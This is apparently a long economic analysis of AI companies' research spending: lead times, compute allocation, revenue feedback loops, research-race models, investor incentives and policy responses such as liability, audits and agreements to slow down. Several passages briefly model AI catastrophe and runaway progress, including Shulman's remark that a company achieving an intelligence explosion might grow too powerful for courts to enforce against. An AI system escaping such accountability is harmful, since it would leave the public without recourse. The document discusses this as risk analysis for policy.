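If AI speeds up research everywhere, a company may get a better model for its money but have less time to profit from it. The table shows the break-even case, then varies its numbers.

| What changes | Gross profit per year of lead | Lead | Research cost | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $20 billion | 6 months | $10 billion | $1.00 |
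| Rivals copy twice as fast | $20 billion | 3 months | $10 billion | $0.50 |
| They do, but research costs half as much | $20 billion | 3 months | $5 billion | $1.00 |
| They do, but the model is worth twice as much | $40 billion | 3 months | $10 billion | $1.00 |
| All three | $40 billion | 3 months | $5 billion | $2.00 |

Faster progress makes research more profitable only if costs fall or gains rise by more than the company's lead over competitors shrinks. A company could repeatedly halve the cost of each improvement and still only break even if its lead also halved each time.

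A short lead is worth even less when customers are slow to switch. If they need two months to test a new model before paying for it, a six-month lead leaves four months of sales, worth $6.7 billion. A three-month lead leaves only one month, worth $1.7 billion, so halving the lead cuts the profit by three-quarters. AI companies therefore have a strong reason to make switching easy, though this may also make it easier for their own customers to leave.

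The length of a training run limits how fast rivals can catch up. Epoch AI points out that even a company that knew how to copy a new model on the day of its release would still have to train its own, which might take three months. Meanwhile, the leader would be improving its next model. In the example, a guaranteed three months is worth $5 billion, so a company could safely spend that much even on a method it expected to leak immediately. A rival could catch up sooner if it can add the improvement to a model it has already trained.

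### Computers for research or for customers

Many of the computers that train and test models can also serve customers, so what research costs an AI company depends on whether it has enough of them for both. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour, and customers would pay $6 for what it produces in that time. If the company can rent more chips, it can serve those customers and do research too, so an hour of research has to be worth only $2. If it can't, each hour of research takes the place of $6 in sales, so the research has to be worth $6. At night, when low demand would otherwise leave chips idle, research costs little more than the electricity.

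A company can also sell computing time now to pay for research later. The company could use an hour for research today, or sell it for $6 and rent three hours next quarter, when new data centers will have lowered the price to $2 an hour. Selling is the better choice unless waiting makes each hour of research less than a third as valuable, for instance because a rival makes the same discovery first. A company with eager customers and a secure lead should therefore sell more now, while one that expects a breakthrough soon should do more research.

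Running AI systems as research assistants is a third use for the computers that run experiments and training. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for coding inside the company had grown 100-fold in six months. Since no share can exceed 100 per cent, it was at most 1 per cent at the start. The final share could have been 5 per cent or 50, which would have very different effects on the rest of the research budget. Either way, the share can't rise another hundredfold. Any further growth in the computing power used for coding has to come from more computers or at the expense of experiments and training.

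Some companies can earn money from a model without selling access to it. CNAS gives the example of better-targeted advertising. A company with $200 billion a year in advertising revenue gains $2 billion if a model raises that revenue by 1 per cent. The company can keep the model secret and still earn income from it, but this option is only open to firms that already have a large business.

### How revenue feeds the next model

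Besides the feedback loop in which AI does the research, a company can have a second one through its revenue. A more capable model brings in more money from customers, which buys the computers and data to produce a still more capable model. Cunningham and colleagues call this an economic feedback loop. The output in their equations can be one AI firm's revenue or a country's GDP.

The money can improve the next model directly, through computers for training, and indirectly, through computers for experiments and AI researchers, which lead to better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues add the strength of these two routes to that of the loop in which AI improves its own algorithms with no new money. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates.

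They leave the measurement of this larger loop to later work, but their other estimates allow a rough calculation. As before, *r* is 1, each 1 per cent rise in effective computing power adds about 0.065 points of capability, and computing power makes up two-thirds of research effort. The calculation ignores purchases of data. For the company to reach the threshold, each extra point of capability would have to raise revenue by about 7.4 per cent.

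| Route | How to calculate its strength | Value |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves algorithms | The three links, with people doing a third of research effort | 0.20 |
| Revenue buys computers for training | 0.074 × 6.5 | 0.48 |
| Revenue buys computers for research | 0.074 × 6.5 × 2/3 | 0.32 |
| Total | | 1.00 |

Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that revenue at AI companies has roughly tripled each year. The best models have recently gained around 15 points a year. If better models caused all of that revenue growth, each point would raise revenue by about 7.5 per cent, and the company would already be at the threshold.

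Better models probably caused much less than that. Many customers are still learning to use abilities that models have had for a year, and their spending would have grown for a while even if progress had stopped. If capability explains half the growth, the total falls to 0.6. Some of the rest may also come from rivals' customers, and a company can't keep growing that way once it has most of them. Revenue still matters a lot, because a company whose AI researchers are too weak to sustain acceleration alone might sustain it with revenue from customers.

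The economic loop is also slower, because a company that wants more chips has to collect the money, sign contracts and wait for someone to build the data center. The calculation assumes the company's orders are too small to raise the price of chips.

### Research that belongs to someone else's business

An AI company also depends on progress in chips, energy and other fields, and its own work can speed up that progress. In Davidson and colleagues' model of linked research sectors, this adds to growth across the whole economy. But a single firm deciding what to spend on research has to consider how much of the benefit it would receive itself.

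Suppose an AI company could cut the price of AI chips by 2 per cent by spending $1 billion on tools for chip designers. If the world buys $500 billion of chips a year, buyers save $10 billion. A company that buys a tenth of them saves $1 billion in the first year, just enough to break even. One that buys a fiftieth saves $200 million and wouldn't pay for the tools. If the chipmakers keep their prices up and take the gain as profit, neither company saves anything.

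A feedback loop between software and chips could be strong enough to accelerate the whole economy even if no firm in it has enough reason to pay for each part. A large buyer has more reason to pay because it keeps more of the saving. A firm that owns the next stage of production also has more reason to pay. For example, Google designs its own AI chips, so it can use a better design in its own data centers without bargaining over the gain.

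### What AI companies spend

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, adding a projected loss of $5.2 billion to revenue of $4.5 billion. The figures come from reports of the company's own "optimistic" projections in December 2025, so they should be close to the final result.

| Anthropic's spending in 2025 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for research and training | $4.1 billion | 42% |
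| Other computing power, mainly to serve customers | $2.7 billion | 28% |
| Staff and everything else | $2.9 billion | 30% |

Revenue covered less than half of this, and investors paid for the rest.

Epoch AI found that the final training runs for released models took up a minority of research computing at OpenAI and at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. If the final run is a tenth of the total, a company that spends $500 million on that run spends $5 billion on research computing altogether. It has to recover all of that from sales, including what it spent on ideas that failed. Spending this much on experiments makes sense if they help the company decide which large runs are worth paying for, as the $1 billion test did in the earlier example.

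A company that copies the leader should need fewer experiments and be able to put more of its computing power into final runs. MiniMax put a larger share into final runs than OpenAI did, but Z.ai did not, and three companies are too few to support a conclusion. Both Chinese companies still spent much more on experiments than on final runs, which suggests that learning from the leader saves them less than one might expect.

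Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Revenue grew by about $5.4 billion, or 47 per cent, from the previous quarter, but costs grew by about $7 billion. An operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the change to $5 billion of computing power that the company rented on short contracts.

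Operating costs for that quarter were therefore about $17.6 billion, nearly twice what the company spent in all of 2025. The extra computers probably helped to earn some of the revenue, so we can't conclude that Anthropic would have made $4.4 billion without the short contracts. But the company was evidently willing to pay high prices to avoid running short of computers. It was like a firm in the chip example that can get another hour only by paying well above $2.

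Customers now pay for nearly all of Anthropic's operating costs, including research. OpenAI has run at a loss and relied on large sums from investors. Cunningham and colleagues note that most spending at AI companies depends more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. They suggest measuring how much extra budget a better model brings in from any source, including new investment. By that measure, a company can have a strong economic loop before it makes a profit, but the loop weakens as soon as investors lose confidence.

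Anthropic is also seeking money from public investors. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, offers about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. The sale would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before fees, enough to cover a little more than nine months of operating costs at the latest rate.

The filing gives reason to doubt that the firm wants only profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. The directors could therefore reject profitable research or fund unprofitable research. The structure doesn't show which they will do more often, and the company still has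 to persuade investors to buy its shares.

### Data centers are not research budgets

Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing power. This is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate and at least 14 times what the share sale would raise, so the company is counting on much higher revenue. The payments will be spread over many years and much of the capacity will serve customers, so the figure is not a research budget.

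If a company builds a $50 billion data center and uses 70 per cent of it for customers, its investment in research capacity is $15 billion. A headline about the $50 billion would overstate that investment more than threefold.

If research suddenly became more valuable than sales, the company could move the chips that serve customers to research and more than triple its research capacity within days, without waiting for construction. It could do this only once, and it would lose the revenue and perhaps the customers. A firm that discovered a way to make its research accelerate might still find the exchange worthwhile, so its current research spending is a poor guide to how much it could spend at short notice. Contracts that promise customers a certain amount of service would limit the switch.

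### Companies that only do research

A few companies try to do without customers for as long as they can. The best known is Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started with two colleagues in June 2024. They announced that the company's first product would be a safe superintelligence and that the company would do nothing else until it had built one. The company raised $1 billion that September and another $2 billion in April 2025, when investors valued it at $32 billion. By the end of 2025 it had released no model.

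Safe Superintelligence is the AI company most like UberTool, since it keeps its results to itself and aims at one very large prize. It offers no product for rivals to distill. But secrecy didn't stop it from losing people, including Daniel Gross, one of its three founders, who left for Meta in the summer of 2025.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, Sutskever argued that Safe Superintelligence's $3 billion went further than it seemed, because larger rivals use much of their computing power to serve customers and have many staff working on products. The difference in research is therefore smaller than the difference in total spending. Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic partly support this, since research computing was only 42 per cent of its total spending. But that came to $4.1 billion in a single year, more than Safe Superintelligence had raised in its first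 year and a half, so the gap in research is still very large.

Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014, and for years DeepMind sold almost nothing to the public. It beat the world's best players at the board game Go and solved a famous problem in predicting the shapes of proteins, but it lost £477 million in 2019, and its budget depended on what Google earned from advertising. In 2020 it reported a profit of £44 million, on revenue from other companies in Google's own group. Its research also made Google's data centers cheaper to cool. An owner with a large business can thus give a closed laboratory both money and somewhere to use its discoveries.

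In the growth model, a research-only company starts with no sales revenue to put back into research, so better know-how can increase its research input only if AI does more of the work or investors provide more money. Investors have difficulty judging such a company, because showing them its best result in enough detail to prove its value may also reveal how to copy it. They can rely instead on the founders' reputations, which were enough for Safe Superintelligence to raise $3 billion. Anthropic was seeking about twenty times as much in November 2026, and it could show investors $17 billion of revenue from the latest quarter.

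## Incentives that could produce very large AI research budgets

A company whose rivals never respond should stop adding to its research budget once the last dollar earns back only a dollar. AI companies do respond to one another, so each must also consider what it would lose by falling behind. For example, Anthropic may lose existing customers if OpenAI finds a much better way to train models. This risk can justify far larger research budgets, and changes in technology, finance and government policy could increase them further.

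### A prize that goes mostly to the winner

In a research race, companies spend on research to win a prize that goes wholly or mostly to the first or best company. Suppose four equal AI companies race for a prize of $5 trillion, the present value of all future profit from leading the industry. Each company sets its budget at the start and can't get the money back. Its chance of winning equals its share of the four companies' total spending.

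If each spends $100 billion, each has a 25 per cent chance. A company that doubles its budget to $200 billion raises its chance to 40 per cent, which is worth another $750 billion. Its rivals have the same reason to spend more, so budgets keep rising until each company spends

prize × (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*²

where *n* is the number of companies. For four companies, that is 5 × 3 ÷ 16, or about $0.94 trillion each. At that level, another $10 billion would raise a company's chance from 25 to about 25.2 per cent, which is worth only about $10 billion.

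| Companies | Each spends | Total | Expected profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.25 trillion | $2.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| 4 | $0.94 trillion | $3.75 trillion | $0.31 trillion |
| 10 | $0.45 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $0.05 trillion |

A company with no rivals would be sure to win, so it would need to spend almost nothing. The budgets in the table come entirely from rivalry, because the size of the prize doesn't depend on how much the companies spend.

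The example assumes that the companies care only about expected profit, can raise any amount of money, and choose their budgets at the same time. It also assumes that spending strongly affects who wins, so a company that spends twice as much as a rival is twice as likely to win as that rival. If it were only 1.4 times as likely, each of the four companies would spend half as much.

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, analyzed a race to make a discovery whose timing is uncertain. Each firm pays for its research at the start, and a larger budget raises its chance of success in any given year. Loury found that each firm invests less when it has more rivals, because it is less likely to win, but still invests more than would be best for society.

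Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*, changed one assumption. Their firms pay for research year by year and stop when somebody wins, so a firm's expected profit is

(*V* × *h* − *x*) ÷ (*a* + *h* + *i*) − *F*

Here *V* is the prize, *x* is the firm's yearly spending, *h* is its yearly rate of success at that spending, *a* is the combined rate of its rivals, *i* is the interest rate and *F* is the cost of entering the race. With a prize of $1 trillion, spending of $50 billion a year, a success rate of 20 per cent, rivals at 60 per cent and interest at 10 per cent, the firm expects about $167 billion before subtracting the cost of entry. More rivals reduce this profit but also make waiting less attractive, since a rival will probably win soon. Lee and Wilde therefore found that each firm spends more when it has more rivals, the opposite of Loury's result.

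AI companies face both upfront and ongoing costs. A long data center contract commits money before anyone knows the result, as in Loury's race, but a company can cut its spending on experiments from one month to the next. Loury's assumption overstates how much a company loses if it doesn't win the race, because it can still use its computers to serve customers.

Around the same time, Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz studied research races that anyone can enter. New firms join as long as they expect a profit, until the industry's total spending uses up the value of the prize. In the table, the total spending of ten companies is already close to that value.

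*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies race theory to companies that also risk causing a catastrophe that would destroy them all. In its model, three companies each choose what share of their computing power to use for research that makes their AI systems more capable. A company that is a year ahead of a rival is 2.5 times as likely as that rival to win. Each company uses half its computing power for research, compared with a third of 1 per cent if being early had no effect on who wins. Each would use only 11 per cent if there were two companies, and as much as the model allows if there were four.

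These figures only illustrate the mechanism, because Gan assumed that three racing companies would use half their computing power for research, then worked out how much arriving early had to matter for this to be true. The model also assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. If the chance is 25 per cent, companies with no reason to arrive first would use about 5 per cent of their computing power for research, so the race explains less of the total. The modelled companies ignore revenue from customers, which real companies depend on.

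### When losers share the prize

The claim that racing firms spend too much depends heavily on the assumption that losers get nothing. A firm's incentive to spend comes from the difference between what winning and losing are worth, so it has less reason to spend if it can lose and still profit by imitating the winner.

Suppose the $5 trillion comes from $500 billion a year in extra profit that lasts indefinitely. If rivals match the winner after six months and competition then removes the extra profit, winning is worth only about $250 billion.

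| What the winner gets | Gap between winning and losing | Each of four companies spends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | $5 trillion | $0.94 trillion | $3.75 trillion |
| 55 per cent, with 15 per cent for each loser | $2 trillion | $0.38 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Extra profit for two years | $1 trillion | $0.19 trillion | $0.75 trillion |
| Extra profit for six months | $0.25 trillion | $0.05 trillion | $0.19 trillion |

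AI companies' current leads are short, so the race would justify about a twentieth of the spending that a permanent lead would.

Leaders of AI companies often talk as if one winner could take everything. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that they discuss artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking), in openly existential terms. But executives who are raising money have a reason to make the prize sound large. CNAS finds substantial concentration among model developers but considers the market's future structure very uncertain.

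Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Anthropic's prospectus described a path to a value above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a value of about $1.4 trillion. These valuations could mean that investors expect both companies to remain large, or that they expect one to win a prize of many trillions but don't know which.

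### Turning money into research

A huge budget is useful only if a company can buy more research with it. Suppose 5,000 people can do the most advanced AI research and all of them have jobs. If their employers spend an extra $10 billion a year on their pay, the average rises by $2 million, but nobody new joins the field that year. If AI systems do the research, a company can spend the money on chips instead. At $2 an hour per chip, $10 billion pays for about 570,000 chips running all year.

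James Miller, an economist at Smith College, described this possibility in "Billion Dollar Bots", a guest post in the 2008 debate reprinted by Hanson and Yudkowsky. Miller's "bots" were brain emulations, programs that reproduce a particular human brain in detail. Because better hardware can make up for poor software, the first bot might need an extremely expensive computer. But a group with $300 million could rent about $3 billion worth of hardware for a thousand off-peak hours, long enough to prove that the bot worked.

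The first bot might think only a tenth as fast as a person, so it would earn very little. Miller expected companies and rich people to pay for one even at a large loss, because its creators would be famous. Everyone would then expect cheaper computers to make bots affordable. Governments might spend trillions on their own projects years before bots did much useful work.

AI companies rent computers for short periods, and AI agents already do a growing share of their research, though Miller's bots haven't arrived. The main obstacle is the supply of chips. If four companies double their budgets in a year when chip factories can't expand, they may double the price and get no more chips. One company can then outbid another without increasing the industry's research. Over several years, high prices should lead to more factories, and the extra spending would buy more research.

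More computers help less if the work AI systems can't do depends on a few people or on experiments that must happen in sequence. A company whose AI systems can do only half of its research has much less reason to buy a million chips than one whose systems can do all of it.

### Longer secrecy

Better protection against copying increases research budgets by making the winner's lead last longer. In the contest, extending the lead from six months to two years raises what four companies spend from about $190 billion to $750 billion. Stronger patents, better security, or methods that don't show in the finished product could extend the lead.

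AI companies have strengthened their defenses against distillation, but the best closed models are still only months ahead of the best open-weight models. There is no good evidence of a change large enough to quadruple that lead, although the advantage from secret research methods might last longer.

Gan considers the opposite case, in which every company publishes its discoveries immediately. Nobody can get ahead, so companies no longer gain by spending more than their rivals. Each company's research also advances everyone's models, so it affects the whole industry's risk as much as its progress. In Gan's model, companies then choose the slow pace they would have chosen together.

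In practice, publication is delayed and incomplete. A company that uses a method for six months before publishing it still gets a head start. Foreign competitors, which Gan's model omits, can also read what the company publishes.

Secrecy can also reduce spending. If each discovery builds on several earlier ones, a company's research may be less productive when it can't learn from its rivals. Stronger protection then makes winning more valuable but each dollar of research less useful.

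### Cheap capital

Companies can spend far more than they earn if investors will wait for the profit. Suppose a $100 billion research program would bring in $250 billion ten years later. If investors want a 10 per cent annual return, that $250 billion is worth $96 billion today, and the company should turn the program down. If they want 5 per cent, it is worth $153 billion, and the same program is worthwhile.

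Miller argued in the 2008 debate that access to capital could also keep followers in a race. The leader might earn more from each dollar, but a follower that expected a profit could raise all the money it needed. Carl Shulman, another guest contributor, replied that this works only if lenders expect repayment, and that a company that achieved an intelligence explosion might become too powerful for any court to make it pay.

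Selling shares suits uncertain research better than borrowing does. Shareholders gain if a project does far better than expected, but lenders receive only the agreed interest and may lose everything if the project fails. Lenders are therefore more willing to fund a data center that the owner could rent to someone else. If an AI company signs a long contract to rent computing power, the data center's owner can borrow against the promised payments. The AI company then gets the computers without taking out a loan, though it must pay for them even if its research fails.

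An AI company's suppliers can also finance it. A chipmaker might invest $10 billion in a company that spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports higher sales, and the AI company gets computers without having to persuade an outside investor. But if AI profits disappoint, the chipmaker could lose both its investment and an important customer. CNAS warns that such circular deals may also concentrate the industry further.

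OpenAI and Anthropic were each seeking tens of billions of dollars in autumn 2026, which suggests that capital is available, but it could disappear quickly. If lenders and shareholders lost confidence at the same time, companies would have to cut research while still paying for data centers they had promised to use.

### Government money

Taxes change research budgets modestly. From 2022, American companies had to spread the deduction for domestic research over five years, until a 2025 law let them take it immediately again. At a tax rate of 21 per cent, deducting $10 billion saves $2.1 billion. For a company that discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, getting that saving immediately is worth about $400 million more than getting it over five years, which makes the research about 4 per cent cheaper. A company without taxable profits has to wait for the benefit, so immediate deduction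 helps large established firms more than start-ups.

Governments can do more by becoming customers. If an agency promises to buy a model that meets certain requirements, the developer takes less risk. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025) describes the first official meeting on the Genesis Mission, an order for the US Department of Energy and science agencies to adopt AI. Officials met representatives of 24 technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI. The meeting shows official demand for AI, but not how much the government will spend.

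The US government has also tried to remove legal obstacles. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* reports that the Justice Department created a task force in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. The government has not created the market for computing power that its AI plan proposed, and private companies have begun developing their own ways to finance computers.

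Military rivalry could produce much larger budgets, because governments don't need to earn a profit. Miller imagined the US and Chinese militaries in a prisoner's dilemma, where both would prefer slower and safer development, but each does better by taking risks whatever the other does. A government in that position might spend trillions. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies already spend a larger share of US GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program did together, so a government crash program would add to spending that is already very high.

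A US congressional advisory commission has recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025). The paper also points out that AI companies have used competition with China as an argument against regulation, which gives them a reason to exaggerate that competition. It expresses doubt that a race to AGI has begun. Hanson, disagreeing with Miller, similarly argued that people need not treat AI as a total war with one winner.

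Government interest might discourage private investment. Shulman thought a state would take over any project that seemed close to an intelligence explosion. If investors expect this, they will expect lower returns from a successful project. The state could spend more than investors would have, but it would have to decide to do so before private research slowed.

### Investors and the end of money

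Investors might also fund research that could destroy the value of their investment. In *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business* (2012), Miller divides the possible results of an AGI project into three kinds. "Unsuccessful" means the investors lose money, and "Riches" means they become extremely wealthy. "Foom" means money stops mattering, because AI has ended scarcity, changed society beyond recognition or killed everyone.

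In *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, Miller explained the argument to Muehlhauser using the example of an asteroid that might destroy humanity. People should be willing to bet everything they own that it will miss, because they will never have to pay if they lose. Similarly, a purely selfish investor can ignore any future in which no investment has value.

Suppose a company returns eight times its investors' money in 10 of 100 equally likely futures and loses all of it in the other 90. The average return is 80 cents per dollar, so investors should refuse. A more reckless plan succeeds in the same 10 futures but wipes out humanity in 40 of the others. Money still matters in 60 futures, and the average return across those is $1.33 per dollar, so the company is a better investment even though it is no more likely to succeed.

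Muehlhauser objected that investors can prevent the danger by refusing to invest. Miller answered with the example of a mine that contains a precious metal and might also contain a monster able to destroy civilization. If other people will finance the mine anyway, one person's refusal changes nothing, so that person might as well invest and share the profit. A selfish investor considers how much their own money raises the chance of disaster, which is usually very little.

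Safety research can suffer for the same reason. Investors have no financial reason to pay for a safety measure that prevents only disasters they ignore. Miller concluded that a company might even make its software incompatible with a safer design, although it would adopt a safer design that also helped the product succeed.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the companies. A catastrophe would harm the leader and the followers equally, so it doesn't affect whether a company would rather lead or follow. The paper calls the result a "suicide region", in which companies rush to release AI even though they expect it to leave them worse off. But in Gan's model, each company's own research adds to the danger, so a company that slows down makes everyone a little safer, including itself. Shared danger therefore restrains a company less if its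 rivals would cause the same disaster without it.

In his printed reply to Miller, Hanson accepts the logic but calls its assumptions extreme and unlikely. Miller imagines one publicly traded company building the whole system and remaking the world overnight. Hanson told Muehlhauser that he expected an entire industry, with several firms competing to make each small part and each innovation adding only a little. In such an industry, no single investment decision would have a substantial chance of making money worthless.

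Today's industry fits neither view well. Several companies release gradually better models, as Hanson expected, but a few each build a complete general model. Miller conceded that past technologies support Hanson's view, but based the argument on the possibility that AI will be different.

Hanson also thought companies with a controlling owner were more likely to attempt ambitious AI projects and to consider outcomes in which money loses its value. Owners can care about survival even when share prices don't reflect it. But that concern helps only if they believe stopping would make a difference, since Miller's mining argument applies to them as well.

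The possibility of Foom can also make a company less attractive to investors. In the earlier example, suppose AI ends scarcity for everyone in 5 of the 10 futures where the investors would have become rich. The company now pays in only 5 of the 95 futures where money matters, and the average return falls to 42 cents. Hanson, in *Miller's Singularity Rising*, credits Miller with the related point that development might slow just before an expected explosion if non-investors would gain or lose as much as investors.

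There is little direct evidence on how investors think about this. Basu reports that Anthropic's prospectus combined ambitious financial plans with a warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors who buy the shares may be ignoring those risks, as Miller predicted, or they may not believe the warning.

### Profit, liability and antitrust

Ordinary investors limit the race by reconsidering what the prize is worth. Spending in the contest is proportional to the prize, so if investors decide the prize is worth $1 trillion instead of $5 trillion, each company's budget falls from $940 billion to $190 billion. The race is also very risky for investors, because three of the four companies lose everything they spent even when the estimate of the prize is right.

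An investor who owns equal shares in all four companies would prefer a cheaper race, because one of the companies will win anyway. Hanson included cross-ownership in his 2008 list of competitive factors, and wrote that firms with large stakes in one another may mind less if another firm wins. Shared ownership restrains spending only if the owners have influence over the companies, and their coordination might break antitrust law.

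Liability makes dangerous research more expensive. Suppose a project has a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 billion in damage. A company that would have to pay for all of it faces an expected cost of $5 billion. If the company has only $100 billion, it would go bankrupt before paying the rest, so its expected cost is $1 billion. Insurance can help, because an insurer that has to cover the damage will charge reckless companies more. But no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that destroyed the economy.

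*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes combining liability with a windfall clause, a commitment to share very large profits. If four companies agreed to divide half of the $5 trillion equally, the winner would get only $2.5 trillion more than each of the others, and each company would spend half as much. The commitment would have to hold even when the winner owed the others about $1.9 trillion.

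Antitrust law can restrain or intensify the race. It reduces the value of winning by preventing one company from controlling the market. But if it prevents four companies from merging into two, total spending in the contest stays at $3.75 trillion instead of falling to $2.5 trillion. It can also stop companies from agreeing to slow down. CNAS recommends clearer guidance on when companies may work together on safety, and Gan distinguishes limits on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output.

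### Reporting and agreements to slow down

An agreement to spend less could benefit every company in the contest. If the four limit themselves to $100 billion each, their chances of winning stay the same and each company's expected profit rises from $310 billion to $1.15 trillion. But each could add $650 billion to its expected profit by secretly doubling its budget, so the agreement works only if the others can detect and punish cheating.

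In Gan's model, the benefit from restraint comes mainly from lower risk. Three racing companies take 18 months to go from automating programming to surpassing human experts in every field. Under a common limit on research that maximized their total expected value, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 6 per cent. If only one company followed that limit, its rivals would still use 35 per cent of their computing power for research, down from 50 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would be 57 per cent.

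The US government has so far relied on voluntary measures. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government met the leading companies in August 2026 and established a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models. On September 29, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta) agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and independent board oversight. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of research. Basu reports that President Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

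Audits can reduce risk without reducing research budgets. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every company devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 per cent. The companies respond to the lower danger by increasing capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, using computers that had served customers. The size of this increase depends on Gan's assumptions, but it shows how companies can keep racing under a safety rule.

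Chan and colleagues want governments to first find out what happens inside companies. They propose standard reports on how much research AI does, how quickly algorithms improve, and how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labor. Outside evaluators could test systems before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies as nuclear inspectors do at power plants. Such reports wouldn't limit spending by themselves, but they would help officials notice an acceleration and help companies trust an agreement.

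Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments could control the pace of AI progress by limiting how much capabilities increase over a given period, requiring adequate safety measures before research continues, and preparing to pause particular work in data centers. These limits would reduce the value of extra spending, since a company would gain nothing by reaching the permitted level faster. But a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except a favored one, and delays would postpone the benefits of AI.

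Some proposed incentives would increase research spending but change its purpose. Tax incentives, grants of computing time, prizes and advance promises to buy a product could attract money to safety research or treatments for neglected diseases. Companies might then do more research without putting all the extra effort into more capable models.

### Whether more money could make progress run away

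A larger budget makes progress faster, but runaway progress requires the growth rate to keep rising without further outside help. In the growth model, a permanently larger budget raises *k*, the rate at which a firm creates know-how. It doesn't change *m*, which determines whether the firm's own progress speeds up or slows down its next gains.

If outside investors permanently multiplied by ten the research effort of the earlier firm, which has *m* = −0.5, its *k* would rise from 0.3 to 3.

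| Year | Original effort: know-how | Growth rate | Ten times the effort: know-how | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 20% | 1 | 290% |
| 5 | 2.1 | 11% | 55 | 30% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 7% | 154 | 14% |
| 20 | 5.1 | 3% | 374 | 6% |

The extra money makes a very large difference, but growth slows from the beginning, and the firm's know-how can never exceed 900. A rival might still reasonably call the first few years an explosion.

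More money can start runaway progress if *m* is already positive and the firm is below its threshold. The earlier firm with *m* = +0.5 lost 40 per cent of its know-how a year and added only 30 per cent. If investors raised its research effort by half, it would add 45 per cent and begin to accelerate. They wouldn't have to raise its effort again, because better know-how would then supply the additional research.

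In the 2008 debate, Shulman went further and argued that ten times the hardware could turn steady improvement into an immediate explosion. In his model, a project's research output equals its computing power times the efficiency of its software, and past research determines that efficiency. More hardware would certainly speed up improvement, but it would keep accelerating only if each discovery improved the software enough. If each doubling of accumulated research raised efficiency by only 50%, the growth rate would fall over time on any fixed number of computers.

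In Gan's model, research spending can also affect the timing of progress more than whether it accelerates. Cutting research's share of a company's computing power from 50 to 25 per cent delays the end of the 18-month period by only about four months, partly because the company's total computing power keeps doubling every six months. Progress accelerates at either level because the model assumes that better AI makes research more productive.

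Money can change *m* itself if budgets respond to progress. Suppose investors see each better model as evidence that the payoff is larger or closer, and provide more money for the next one. This raises *e*, the response of research input to know-how, and could turn slowing progress into accelerating progress. If investors increase funding for unrelated reasons, such as lower interest rates, progress may also speed up, but the cause is then outside the firm, so it isn't runaway progress.

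Even investors who increase funding after every improvement will eventually run out of money. A research budget of $500 billion a year would exceed the annual output of the United States after six doublings. Long before then, further acceleration would have to come from cheaper computers or from AI systems that got more research out of existing computers.
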